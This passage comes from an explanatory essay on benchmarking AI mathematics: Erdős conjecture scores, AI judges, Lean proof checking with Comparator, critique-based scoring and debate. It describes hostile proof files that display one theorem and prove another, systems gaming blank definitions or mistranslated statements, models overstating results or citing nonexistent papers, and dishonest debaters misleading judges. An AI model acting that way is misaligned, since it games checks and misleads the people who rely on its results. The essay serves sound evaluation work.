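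All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, while the successful ones in the table cost less than $4,600 in total. Reporting only the cost of the successes would make the results look nearly fifty times cheaper than they were.

The score may still underestimate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and run out of money while translating it into Lean. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, on unit distances, took 18 pages in prose. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the prose version could cite. This is partly why Epoch AI did not use Lean for its other set of open problems. FrontierMath Erdős also gives no credit for showing that a conjecture implies a famous open problem, though many mathematicians would consider such a result definitive.

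### From 2 solutions to 17

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures (25%) by 29 October 2026. This figure and the 3% from two months earlier measure different things, so they do not show how much AI improved over that time.

The 3% is one model's score, with one attempt at each conjecture and a fixed budget. The 17 include solutions by anyone, with any amount of money, human help and repeated attempts. They also include all five conjectures in the table above, so Epoch AI already knew of five solutions when it published the 3% score. OpenAI's October release then settled many of the conjectures at once.

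The larger figure shows that at least a quarter of the conjectures could be solved with the methods available that autumn. Most of the 66 failures at launch may still have been beyond any system, but at least 15 were not. A score with a $300 limit is therefore a poor guide to what a well-funded laboratory can do with its best model.

However, the larger figure doesn't show that any one system could solve all 17, or how much of the increase came from better models rather than more computing or human help. Nobody has counted the failed attempts, so the figure isn't a success rate. The 51 conjectures that remained may include some that hardly anyone had tried. To measure progress since September, a tester would have to run a newer model under the original rules and compare its score with Astra's score of two.

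Memorisation cannot explain the models' official scores up to that date, because the latest training cutoff Epoch AI knew of for any model it had tested was June 2026, before anyone had solved any of the 68 problems.

### Answers that no program can check

Many open questions don't have a checkable object as their answer and are hard to state in Lean. For these, a tester can still use language models to screen the answers and leave the final decision to people.

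Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) compiled *UQ*, a set of 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They filtered about three million unanswered questions by age, views and votes, which left 33,916. Language models reduced these to 7,685, and human reviewers chose the final 500. The subjects range from mathematics to identifying a novel from a half-remembered plot.

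The screening models check an answer in several stages and reject it if it fails any of them. Nie and colleagues tested different versions on 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, for which they had the answer key. The most precise version passed 40 answers, and only 16 of those were right. It also rejected 49 of the 65 right answers.

Screening gets less reliable as right answers become rarer. If only five of the 500 answers had been right, then at the same error rates about 4% of the answers that passed would have been right, instead of 40%. In the real test, answers to 144 of the unsolved questions passed. People managed to check 91 of them, and only 10 (about 11%) were correct. Many of the others cited papers that do not exist. These results are from August 2025, so they are weak evidence about current models, but a tester still can't use a pass rate as a score without knowing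 how often the screen is wrong.

*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) dates from September 2026 or later and uses 46 problems in mathematics and 36 in theoretical physics from the research literature. It favours problems whose solutions are comparatively easy to check. Seven AI systems each submitted one answer to every problem, and four AI models, with no human judges, assessed each answer separately. A judge can classify an answer that falls short of a full solution as partial progress and rate that progress as trivial, nontrivial or a breakthrough.

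One problem concerns Linus Pauling's estimate of the number of certain arrangements on a network. The question is whether the estimate's error vanishes as each point gains more neighbours, however large the network is. Qwen3.8-Max proved that it does only for networks that are not too large compared with the number of neighbours, and received partial credit. GPT-6 Astra gave a bound on the error that does not depend on the network's size, and all four judges accepted it as a solution.

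The table shows how many of the 82 problems each judge considered solved, for five of the seven systems.

| System | Judged by GPT-5.6 Sol | Judged by Kimi K3 | Judged by GLM-5.3 | Judged by Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

Astra's average is 14.0%, and it leads under every judge. The other results are much less certain. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most generous judge of OpenAI's two models and the strictest judge of all the others, including the two that the table omits. This could be bias, since Nie and colleagues found that models tend to overrate answers from their own company's models, or GPT-5.6 Sol could be a better judge and OpenAI's answers really were better. The verdicts alone cannot show which explanation is right, and no human experts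 had checked them.

The judges agreed even less about whether the systems overstated their results. GPT-5.6 Sol found overstatement in 25 of the 82 answers from GLM-5.3-Flash, while GLM-5.3 found it in 76. Ratings of partial progress also varied a lot, so I would treat the full solutions that all four judges accepted as the most useful output. Astra had eight of these, which experts could check in a reasonable time.

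### Grading importance and earlier effort

A count of solved problems means more if the tester graded the problems beforehand. FrontierMath: Open Problems uses four grades. A "moderately interesting" problem is at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it. A "solid result" would please a strong researcher in the area. A "major advance" would get attention across a broad field such as number theory, and a "breakthrough" would interest the typical mathematician in any field.

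For the pilot, contributors also estimated how many mathematicians had seriously tried each problem, with answers ranging from 2–4 to 50–100. They then guessed how long the person best placed to solve each problem would need, working full time, to have an even chance of success. These guesses ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, though Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* reports that contributors thought the guesses might be no better than noise.

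Even careful grades of a problem's importance can be wrong. The first problem on the list that AI solved was a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 but could not prove. Brian had rated it moderately interesting and, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, planned to publish the solution. In July Epoch AI removed the problem because it decided in hindsight that the problem was not notable enough. That decision may well be right, but people look harder at a problem's importance once AI has solved it. If testers downgrade only solved problems, AI's record will look worse than it is.

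To limit such arguments, Epoch AI stated publicly in advance that a solution would count for less if a person supplied the main idea, if an overlooked paper already contained most of the solution, if a company had simply run an enormous search, or if the checker had accepted something weaker than the mathematicians intended.

People can judge only afterwards whether a solution contains a new idea. Bloom wants to know if the methods solve other problems or are tricks that work once, and he warns that finding out may take years or decades.

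### When the solution was already in print

Binder contrasts the results of 2026 with ten obscure Erdős problems. Those ten already had published solutions, which GPT-5 had found before OpenAI's announcement in October 2025. Bloom's website listed the problems as open, but this meant only that he did not know of a solution.

Finding the solutions was useful, but it was a mistake to count a successful search as a proof. The same confusion can affect a formal study. Google DeepMind's Aletheia system worked through 700 Erdős problems labelled "open", and the project reported 13 successes. Jiang and colleagues explain that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proofs, because some of the 13 were solutions found in the literature and nobody had separately confirmed that all 700 problems were open. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) credits Aletheia with solving four open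 problems on its own.

A proof checker can't show that a result is new, because it also accepts proofs of old theorems. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro solved several Erdős problems, and another AI system formalized the proofs in Lean, a proof checker. One of the problems, number 397, turned out to have appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Testers can reduce the risk by choosing problems that specialists have studied closely, as Bloom did, because those are less likely to have an overlooked solution. They can also have an AI system search the literature before the test and drop any problem whose answer it finds. Cutting off internet access during the test keeps the model being tested from searching for a solution, but it could still recall a paper from its training data. If the model succeeds, somebody still has to look for earlier versions of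 its argument. Many legitimate proofs combine known results, so that person may have to judge how much of the argument is new.

### A test that shrinks

Once a solution is published, the problem is no longer a fair test for models that may have trained on it. Epoch AI's remedy for FrontierMath Erdős is to drop the conjectures solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. For a model with training data up to November 2026, that would leave at most 51 of the 68 conjectures.

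This keeps the comparison free of memorised answers but makes older models look worse. All five conjectures that Astra settled are among those dropped, so its recorded score on the remaining 51 is zero. If a newer model solved three of the 51, some of its lead over Astra would come from how the set was reduced. The tester should at least run Astra again on the same 51, with the same budget. The remaining conjectures are also likely to be harder on average, so a score on them isn't comparable to one on the original 68.

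There are many unsolved problems to replace the lost ones, but finding replacements of the same quality is harder. Bloom's catalogue had 652 unsolved problems when he made his selection, and Nie and colleagues had more than 7,000 candidate questions left over. Bloom had already picked the most interesting tenth of his catalogue, however, so replacements would have to come from the rest or from another specialist with different tastes.

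## Checking proofs that no person has read

FrontierMath Erdős and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis both rely on Lean to confirm arguments that nobody has read. How much a tester can conclude from a Lean check depends on which parts of the work it covers and which are left to people.

### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematics in Lean starts with definitions. For example, a prime might be defined as a whole number above 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself. A formal statement then combines defined terms into an exact claim, and a proof records the steps that lead to it.

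Suppose Lean's library contains a theorem that the square of every even number is even, and an earlier step in a proof has shown that *n* is even. The next step applies the theorem to *n* and concludes that *n*² is even. A small program called the kernel checks that the theorem applies to *n*, that the earlier step supplies the condition the theorem needs, and that the conclusion is the one claimed. The kernel checks every step this way and rejects the proof if any step fails.

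Authors rarely write out such small steps. They use tactics, programs that search for the steps. According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel checks whatever a tactic produces, so a faulty tactic cannot get a false theorem accepted. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as the minimum machinery needed to build and check expressions in Lean's logic. Because the kernel is small, people can study it closely and write independent versions.

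An author can leave a gap in a proof by writing `sorry`, or declare an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. A single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on and also reveals any use of `sorry`. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, and anything else on the list needs an explanation.

### How a correct proof can prove the wrong thing

The kernel does not know what the author meant. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, give an example from a textbook: a nonempty set of real matrices that is closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. A natural translation into Lean would be:

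```lean
theorem one_mem (n : ℕ) (G : Set (Matrix (Fin n) (Fin n) ℝ))
    (nonempty : G.Nonempty)
    (products : ∀ A ∈ G, ∀ B ∈ G, A * B ∈ G)
    (inverses : ∀ A ∈ G, A⁻¹ ∈ G) :
    1 ∈ G
```

This is false, although it looks right. Some matrices have no inverse, and a mathematician who says "closed under inverses" assumes that every matrix in the set has one. Lean's library, Mathlib, defines an "inverse" for every matrix, which is zero when no actual inverse exists. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets all three conditions without containing the identity. Adding the condition that every matrix in *G* is invertible fixes the statement.

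If a benchmark accepts either a proof or a disproof, a mistake like this makes a true theorem false as stated, and a system can score an easy point by giving the zero matrix as a counterexample.

Translation mistakes can also make a statement trivially true. A continuous function *f* on a closed interval has a highest point, so there is an *x* such that *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) for every *y*. If a translator swaps the order and writes that for every *y* there is an *x* with *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*), the proof takes one line, because *x* can equal *y*. Lean will accept that proof, even though it doesn't show that *f* has a highest point.

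### How often translations are wrong

Zhang and colleagues took 227 statements from four university textbooks and had AI systems translate them into Lean. One system, built around GPT-5.2, could search for definitions and read Lean's error messages. It produced 198 translations that compiled, meaning that they were valid Lean code. Two AI judges accepted 131, and three people reviewed the other 67. A majority of the reviewers found 54 of those unfaithful, so at least 27% of the translations that compiled differed in meaning from the textbook statements.

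Lean's error messages contributed to these mistranslations, because a model that keeps editing until the errors stop can end up with a different theorem. When GPT-5.2 worked without tools, 54 translations compiled and the judges rejected nine. With error messages, 203 compiled and the judges rejected 76. The messages still helped overall, raising the number of accepted translations from 45 to 127.

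Newer models do far better. More than 94% of the translations from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 compiled. An AI judge rejected some of these, and two other AI runs reviewed the rejected ones. They found one real error from Astra and three from Opus, about 0.5% and 1.4% of the translations that compiled. The true error rates could be higher, because nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted. The models may also have seen the textbooks in training, and research papers use less familiar definitions.

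As translators improve, an AI judge's objections become less informative. Suppose a share *e* of translations is wrong, and the judge rejects a share *f* of the good ones and misses a share *m* of the bad ones. The share of its rejections that are real errors is

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

Suppose a checker flags 10% of correct translations and misses 10% of wrong ones. If 30% of all translations are wrong, 79% of the flagged ones will be wrong, but if only 1% are wrong, that share falls to 8%. In the second case, a tester would spend most of the reviewing time on false alarms.

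Human reviewers miss errors too. The three who scored the faulty matrix statement for faithfulness gave it 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

It helps to have two people or systems translate the statement separately, then try to prove in Lean that each version implies the other. *SemantEq* (2026) is one of several methods for this. Zhang and colleagues tried an earlier method on 183 pairs of accepted translations and proved 113 of the pairs equivalent. The search ended without a proof for the other 70, which may well have been equivalent too. Equivalent translations can still be wrong, because two translators can make the same mistake.

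In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) check a translation by testing what it implies and what implies it, then comparing the results with what the original sentence should imply. On a collection of statements whose errors were known, this method caught 89.6% of the faulty statements and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the good ones, while an AI judge caught 63.3% of the faulty ones.

### Comparator

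Once a tester trusts a formal statement, the submission must prove that exact statement. Lean lets authors add notation and redefine terms, so a hostile file could display the right theorem while proving a different one. The file can also run arbitrary code on the computer that compiles it. Lean's manual treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends a program called Comparator when the stakes are high.

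Lean's *Comparator* documentation describes the process:

1. The tester writes a challenge file that contains the trusted statement, with `sorry` in place of a proof.
2. The AI system submits a file with the same statement and a full proof.
3. Comparator compiles each file in a sandbox, which keeps the code away from the rest of the computer, and exports the results as data.
4. It compares every definition that the statement depends on and rejects the submission if any of them differ.
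5. It confirms that the proof uses only the axioms the tester has permitted.
6. It runs the proof through Lean's kernel and, if the tester wishes, through a second kernel called nanoda.

The tester still has to trust Lean's logic, at least one of the kernels, Comparator, the sandbox, and the operating system and hardware. The tester must also not have compiled the submission beforehand, because compiling it could have altered the challenge file. Most importantly, the tester must have stated the intended theorem correctly in the challenge file.

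Comparator cannot fully grade a challenge that leaves a definition blank. Suppose a tester asks a system to fill in a statement *S* and prove that the Riemann hypothesis holds exactly when *S* does, expecting *S* to be "true" or "false". The system can instead define *S* as the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one line, so someone has to inspect what the system puts in the blank. The Erdős benchmark avoids this problem by asking for a proof of a fixed conjecture or its negation.

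Epoch AI took 50 of that benchmark's 68 formal statements from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. An AI system wrote the other 18, and Thomas Bloom reviewed each one against the original problem. This is about the best current practice, because an expert approved those statements before any model had proved them.

### The written proof may be a different proof

AI companies often publish an ordinary paper alongside the Lean code, but the code may not certify the paper's argument. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1, with a faulty proof that factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². When they asked the model to put this proof into Lean, it used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced code that compiled. The code therefore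 proved the statement even though the written proof was wrong.

A similar mismatch appears in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest result in the Lean code needs five, so it is weaker, and its proof uses a different infinite series. The Lean code therefore does not verify the paper's lemma, and anyone who wants to use the lemma elsewhere has to check the written proof. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the lemma is false.

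They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in every mathematical text is harder than the halting problem, so no computer program can do it. A person or a program may still be able to settle what one particular paper means, but because of this result, testers should mark the theorem and the paper separately.

### OpenAI's October release

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 contained 722 papers. They cover 372 problems, about 9% of the roughly 4,000 that the model had tried. The share falls to 6% if only the problems that OpenAI called fully solved are counted. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier announcement had given a rate of 45%.

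Of the 719 papers, 300 (42%) have a complete Lean proof, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Verge. Some problems have several papers, so the share of problems with a complete proof may be higher or lower.

OpenAI warned that the papers had reached different stages of checking and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). The day after releasing them, the company withdrew three papers because of a single sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two had borrowed from it. Within four days OpenAI had also repaired 14 others. The 17 withdrawn or repaired papers are about 2% of the total, but few people had had time to read the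 rest, so the true error rate was probably higher.

#### Two results that need different amounts of checking

One of the most important papers in the release concerns the zeta function. The unproved part of the Riemann hypothesis was about zeros in the vertical strip where the real part lies between 0 and 1. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a sliver along each edge of the strip, which narrows with distance from the real axis. The OpenAI model proved that no zeros have a real part above 7/8, and a symmetry of the function then rules out zeros in the strip with a real part below 1/8. The result also covers a wider family, the Dirichlet *L*-functions.

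The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement is only nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function. An expert can read those lines in minutes. Someone outside OpenAI has repeated the computer check. In November, Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis confirmed the claim about the zeta function by a different method, since it shows that all its nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2. The claim about other *L*-functions still depends on OpenAI's proof.

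Another paper in the release contains a claimed proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. This is a version of David Hilbert's tenth problem, posed in 1900. The proof is 62 pages long but relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote about it. If each of the three papers has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is about 86%.

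A complete Lean proof would remove this uncertainty because it would have to include proofs of both supporting results. A Lean proof that assumes them would show only that the conclusion follows if they are true. An author can assume an unproved result either as an extra axiom or as an extra condition in the formal statement, so a tester should check for both.

#### What people have confirmed since

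By 10 October nobody had confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements match the original problems. Some are easier to confirm because Epoch AI had published its 68 Erdős statements a month before the release, so a tester can check OpenAI's proofs of those conjectures against statements that OpenAI did not write.

OpenAI's earlier release of ten results also included an index that could reduce the reading. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that the index lists 12 main statements, with the location of each in the code and the axioms it relies on, so a specialist could read those statements instead of the whole proof. noze warns that a mistake in one of them causes no error message, only "a theorem that is true and off target".

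The backlog of papers without Lean proofs may also shrink quickly. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on 11 November that Anthropic could now formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, down from 11 days in September. The start-up Axiom Math had formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which fills tens of thousands of pages, and independent experts were satisfied with its work. But in May a paper in which Meta claimed to have formalised 26 textbooks had turned out to be full of errors, so testers shouldn't rely on a company's own claims.

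### What a certificate leaves to people

A tester can treat a theorem as proved if its statement is trusted and the Comparator run succeeds. This does not establish whether the result is new, whether it matters or whether anyone can explain it.

A theorem can be new and important even if most of the ideas behind it are old, as the zeta result shows. The number theorist Frank Calegari called it "a very strong intermediate result" that nobody had expected without a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Yet the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together, and Leech and colleagues doubt that it is very original.

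#### Is an unread proof knowledge?

Hilbert defined a proof as a sequence of formal statements in which each is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. A Lean proof fits that definition better than almost any proof in a journal. Nesterov (2026) writes in *Can AI truly prove anything?* that he knows of no mathematician who has ever tried to submit an article written strictly in Hilbert's system. In practice, mathematicians have accepted an argument as a proof if it persuades other mathematicians.

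Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, thinks persuasion is essential. On this view, a paper certifies that a mathematician has completely understood a piece of mathematics, and writing the paper is an irreplaceable part of reaching that understanding. Papers written without it have little mathematical value to people, even if they prove important theorems.

A proof that no person has read can still let people know *that* a theorem is true. Someone who has read the nine-line statement about the zeta function, and knows that the kernel accepted its proof, has excellent grounds for believing it. Those grounds include trust in software and hardware, but the usual alternative is trust in referees, who also miss errors. Axiom reports that it found 96 errors, all minor, in 47 published papers while formalising the classification.

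Checking a proof that no person has read doesn't tell mathematicians why the result is true. A number theorist can use the zeta result without understanding its proof to bound how far the count of primes differs from its predicted value, but extending the method to another problem would require understanding how it works. Weinreich suggests giving "co-ownership" of a result to any mathematician who can show an author's level of understanding, even after publication. Testers could keep a similar record of which certified results someone can now explain.

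### The advisory group and the replies

On 21 September 2026, two weeks after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, nine leading mathematicians founded the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence. The group surveyed mathematicians, received more than 600 replies and published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) on 29 September. It wants the usual preprint, peer review and talks for any result that a mathematician fully understands, but most of its recommendations are for results that nobody yet understands.

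OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published with the October release a week later, says that the company consulted the group and drew on its advice. OpenAI followed some of the group's recommendations and put off others.

| The group's recommendation | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Formalise proofs as far as possible and state which ones lack a Lean proof | Lean proofs for about 300 papers, with more promised |
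| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave statistics on attempted problems |
| Publish the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time and the cost for each result | Prompts and summaries for ten results; an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring alternatives |
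| Cite related work and write readable papers | Promised better citations and exposition in future releases |
| Fund human understanding, with existing nonprofits distributing the money | Promised workshops, conferences and special programmes, with details to follow |

The group also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. OpenAI replied that such testing is important for developing tools that speed up research, and that it was working to release the model responsibly.

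The count of failures is probably the most valuable item on the list for measuring AI. The group also asks for a challenge file with each formal proof, which would let outsiders run Comparator themselves.

In an essay drafted in July and revised in September, Weinreich rejects the whole approach and urges mathematicians not to use AI at all. Weinreich argues that checking large numbers of AI papers would be dull work, and that companies would soon give it to machines too. If that happens, a release could satisfy every technical recommendation without anyone understanding the results.

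### A checking procedure

A tester who receives a Lean proof that nobody has read can take these steps in order.

1. Write down the claim in words, then find or write a formal statement without looking at the submission's version. A statement that experts approved before the proof existed is best.
2. Read every definition that the statement uses. Try awkward cases such as zero, the empty set and a matrix with no inverse, and confirm that at least one real example meets all the conditions.
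3. Get a second, independent translation and ask Lean to prove that the two are equivalent. If it cannot, have a specialist compare them.
4. Look for conditions in the statement that assume an unproved result. If there are any, record the theorem as conditional.
5. Put the statement in a challenge file on a clean machine, and do not compile the submission there first.
6. Run Comparator with only the three standard axioms and with the second kernel switched on. If the challenge left any definition blank, have a person inspect what the system put there.
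7. Publish the challenge file, the software versions and the output, so that others can repeat the check.
8. Search the literature for earlier proofs, and ask specialists how much the result matters.
9. Mark the written paper separately, including any lemma that differs from the Lean version, and record whether anyone can yet explain the argument.

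## Judging answers that can only be checked in part

Many answers never get a Lean proof, and some questions have no formal statement to prove. A tester can still look for mistakes, which is often much easier than confirming the whole answer. In the 18th century Leonhard Euler conjectured that it takes at least five fifth powers of positive whole numbers to add up to another fifth power. Suppose an AI system submits a 100-page proof of this. A tester can reject it without reading it, because anyone with a calculator can check the counterexample 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

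Mathematicians needed a computer search to find this witness in 1966. An error can be hard to find even when it is easy to check, so a test based on criticism needs critics who have a reason to look.

### How critique-resilient benchmarking works

Marro and colleagues give that job to rival AI models. Their method, critique-resilient benchmarking, needs no answer key. In each round, one model writes a question and another answers it.

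1. The questioner writes a question and its own answer.
2. Every other model looks for a fault in either. One confirmed fault removes the question, so a questioner cannot win by asking something impossible or ambiguous.
3. The answerer attempts the question, and loses if it gives up.
4. The questioner either accepts the answer, in which case the answerer wins, or points to a specific error.
5. The two models can argue about the alleged error for up to five turns each.
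6. The remaining models judge that one claim. A unanimous verdict stands, and otherwise a person decides.

A critic can also object that an answer is too obscure, meaning it leaves out steps a judge would need to check it in the time allowed. If the judges agree, the answerer loses, so the score partly measures clarity. A correct proof that nobody can follow would fail here, though it would pass a Lean check.

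One dispute from the experiment shows how little a judge may need to read. In an answer about operators, which are a kind of infinite matrix, the answerer took the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues and called it the "trace norm". The critic pointed out that this is the Hilbert–Schmidt norm, and that the trace norm is the sum of the eigenvalues' absolute values. For eigenvalues of 3 and 4, the Hilbert–Schmidt norm is 5 and the trace norm is 7. The answerer conceded, and five of the six judges upheld the criticism. GPT-3.5 voted against it, although it called the criticism valid in its explanation, so the claim went to a person.

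### Turning wins into scores

A statistical model converts the wins and losses into scores:

P(answer survives) = σ(β − α − δ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Here β is the answerer's strength. The questioner's strength, α, combines how hard its questions are with how well it catches errors. The last term, δ, is how much harder this question is than the questioner's usual ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming one half.

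If β = 1.2, α = 0.5 and δ = 0.3, the difference is 0.4 and the answer has about a 60% chance of surviving. For a harder question from the same questioner, with δ = 1.1, the difference is −0.4 and the chance falls to about 40%. In practice, a computer works backward from the recorded outcomes to find the values that fit them best, so nobody has to rate the questions for difficulty.

The probabilities depend only on differences between the strengths, so adding 1 to every α and every β changes nothing. The scores therefore compare models within one group and have no fixed zero. If every model improved equally at both roles, the scores would stay the same, so a tester who wants to measure progress over several years has to keep some old models in the group.

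The outcomes also cannot show whether an answer survived because the question was easy or because the questioner missed an error. The answerer gets the credit in both cases, so Marro and colleagues gave up on the idea of scoring question-writing and criticism separately.

### What the experiment found

Eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, were each asked to write one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, for a total of 352 questions. The seven other models attempted each question, for a total of 2,464 attempts. After the first stage, 271 questions and 1,897 attempts remained. The four strongest models wrote a valid question in every area, while GPT-3.5 did so in only eight, even with five tries per area.

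People spent about 90 hours judging 186 disputed claims, or roughly half an hour per claim. Most of the claims came from trial runs and rejected questions. First Proof's referees spent 11 or 12 hours per proof, but their material was much harder.

The models' ranking as answerers was similar to their ranking in three mathematics competitions, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85, where 1 would mean the same order. But four of the eight models scored at least 89% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, while the other four scored no more than 20%. A test that placed the stronger four above the weaker four, but ordered the models within each group at random, would have an average rank correlation of 0.76. The result is therefore good evidence that the method can tell a strong model from a weak one, but much weaker evidence that it can rank the best models.

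When fitted to some of the questions, the scores also correctly predicted 92% of outcomes on the rest. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 65% of the time.

Marro and colleagues then replaced the human judges with AI models, including weak ones, and the rankings hardly changed (correlations between 0.98 and 1). They conclude on their project page that if GPT-3.5 can benchmark GPT-5.2, "human mathematicians can benchmark next-generation models". This claim is much stronger than the experiment supports, because the human judges had received only 44 disputes about answers, about 2% of the 1,897 attempts. Even a very bad judge could not have moved the rankings far.

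Most winning answers "survived criticism" only in the sense that the questioner, a single rival model, had looked at them and found nothing to object to. Answerers won 1,226 times, and the questioner accepted the answer in 1,201 of those cases (98%).

### When the critics make the same mistakes

A wrong answer survives if every critic misses the error. To estimate how often this happens, Marro and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-5.4, look for pairs of surviving answers to the same question that could not both be right. It found 160 among 3,779 pairs (4%), and each conflict means that at least one wrong answer survived. The rate was 15% to 18% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, but at most 0.4% when both answers came from the four strongest models.

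The researchers take this as a sign that fewer wrong answers will go undetected as models improve. They may be right, but two models that make the same mistake also give compatible answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and models from the same developer.

A small correlation can matter a lot. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged the same claims. Suppose the two models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and the correlation between their mistakes is ρ. The share of false claims that both accept is then

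p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, both would accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time if their errors were independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' written verdicts, both would accept 2.1% of false claims, about four times as many.

Adding more judges helps less than one would expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI models judged how pairs of sentences relate logically, for example whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which makes the nine equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

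Choosing critics from different developers may only slightly reduce the errors they share. When Gorbett and colleagues read verdicts from the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another method of reading the activity. More accurate critics would probably help more than more varied ones. Similarly, in *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small models beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points.

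None of these studies rewarded a model for finding a specific error in a proof, so a critic rewarded for this may do better. A tester should still not count eight critics as eight independent checks.

### A stronger model as the source of truth

Marro and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to test their main assumption, that finding errors is easier than avoiding them. GPT-5.4 judged only 16% of GPT-3.5's answers to be correct but agreed with 95% of its verdicts on criticisms. Across all eight models, the share of answers judged correct ranged from 16% to 99%, while agreement with verdicts on criticisms ranged only from 88% to 96%.

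This comparison is weaker than it looks. The researchers also published F1 scores, which ignore cases where both models answer no, and these scores are almost exactly what they would be if there were no such cases. Nearly all the agreement was therefore of one kind, presumably on criticisms that both models accepted. A judge that upheld every criticism would have scored about as well, so we can learn little from the figures about whether a weak model can recognise an unfounded one.

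GPT-5.4 can also be wrong, and it may share some of the other models' mistakes. Using its answers as the standard means relying again on an unconfirmed answer key, which the method was supposed to replace. This is reasonable for a rough check on much weaker models, but the strongest model available can't be checked this way because there is no stronger model to compare it with.

The questions were also well within human ability. One asked for the radical of an ideal, a standard exercise in an algebra course. GPT-5.4 graded at least 97% of the four strongest models' answers as correct. Researchers could validate the method only because people could still follow the mathematics. It is unknown whether the method works on mathematics that people can't follow, and a similar experiment could not settle this because someone would need to know the right answers.

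Some fields may not suit the method. Marro and colleagues exclude subjective questions, where an answer can be poor without containing a definite error, and warn that it can be hard to refute a claim that something exists if the argument doesn't construct it. For open-ended answers, the choice of judge matters much more. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found that a majority vote of five AI judges matched human preferences no better than the best single judge. It also cites a study in which the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time when all twelve AI judges preferred the same response.

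### Debate

The argument between questioner and answerer is a small example of debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Two equally strong systems defend opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

Suppose a debater defends a proof with 1,000 steps. The opponent says which tenth of it contains an error, the debater divides that tenth into ten parts, and the opponent chooses again. After three choices, one step is left, and the judge needs to check only that step.

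In theoretical work, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed debates in which the honest side needs only a modest amount of computing, even against a dishonest opponent with vastly more. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that a judge may need to inspect very little of the transcript. But the judge has to get the small questions right, because a dishonest debater may learn to steer the argument towards questions the judge systematically gets wrong. An argument can also be persuasive but hard to break into parts that a judge can assess.

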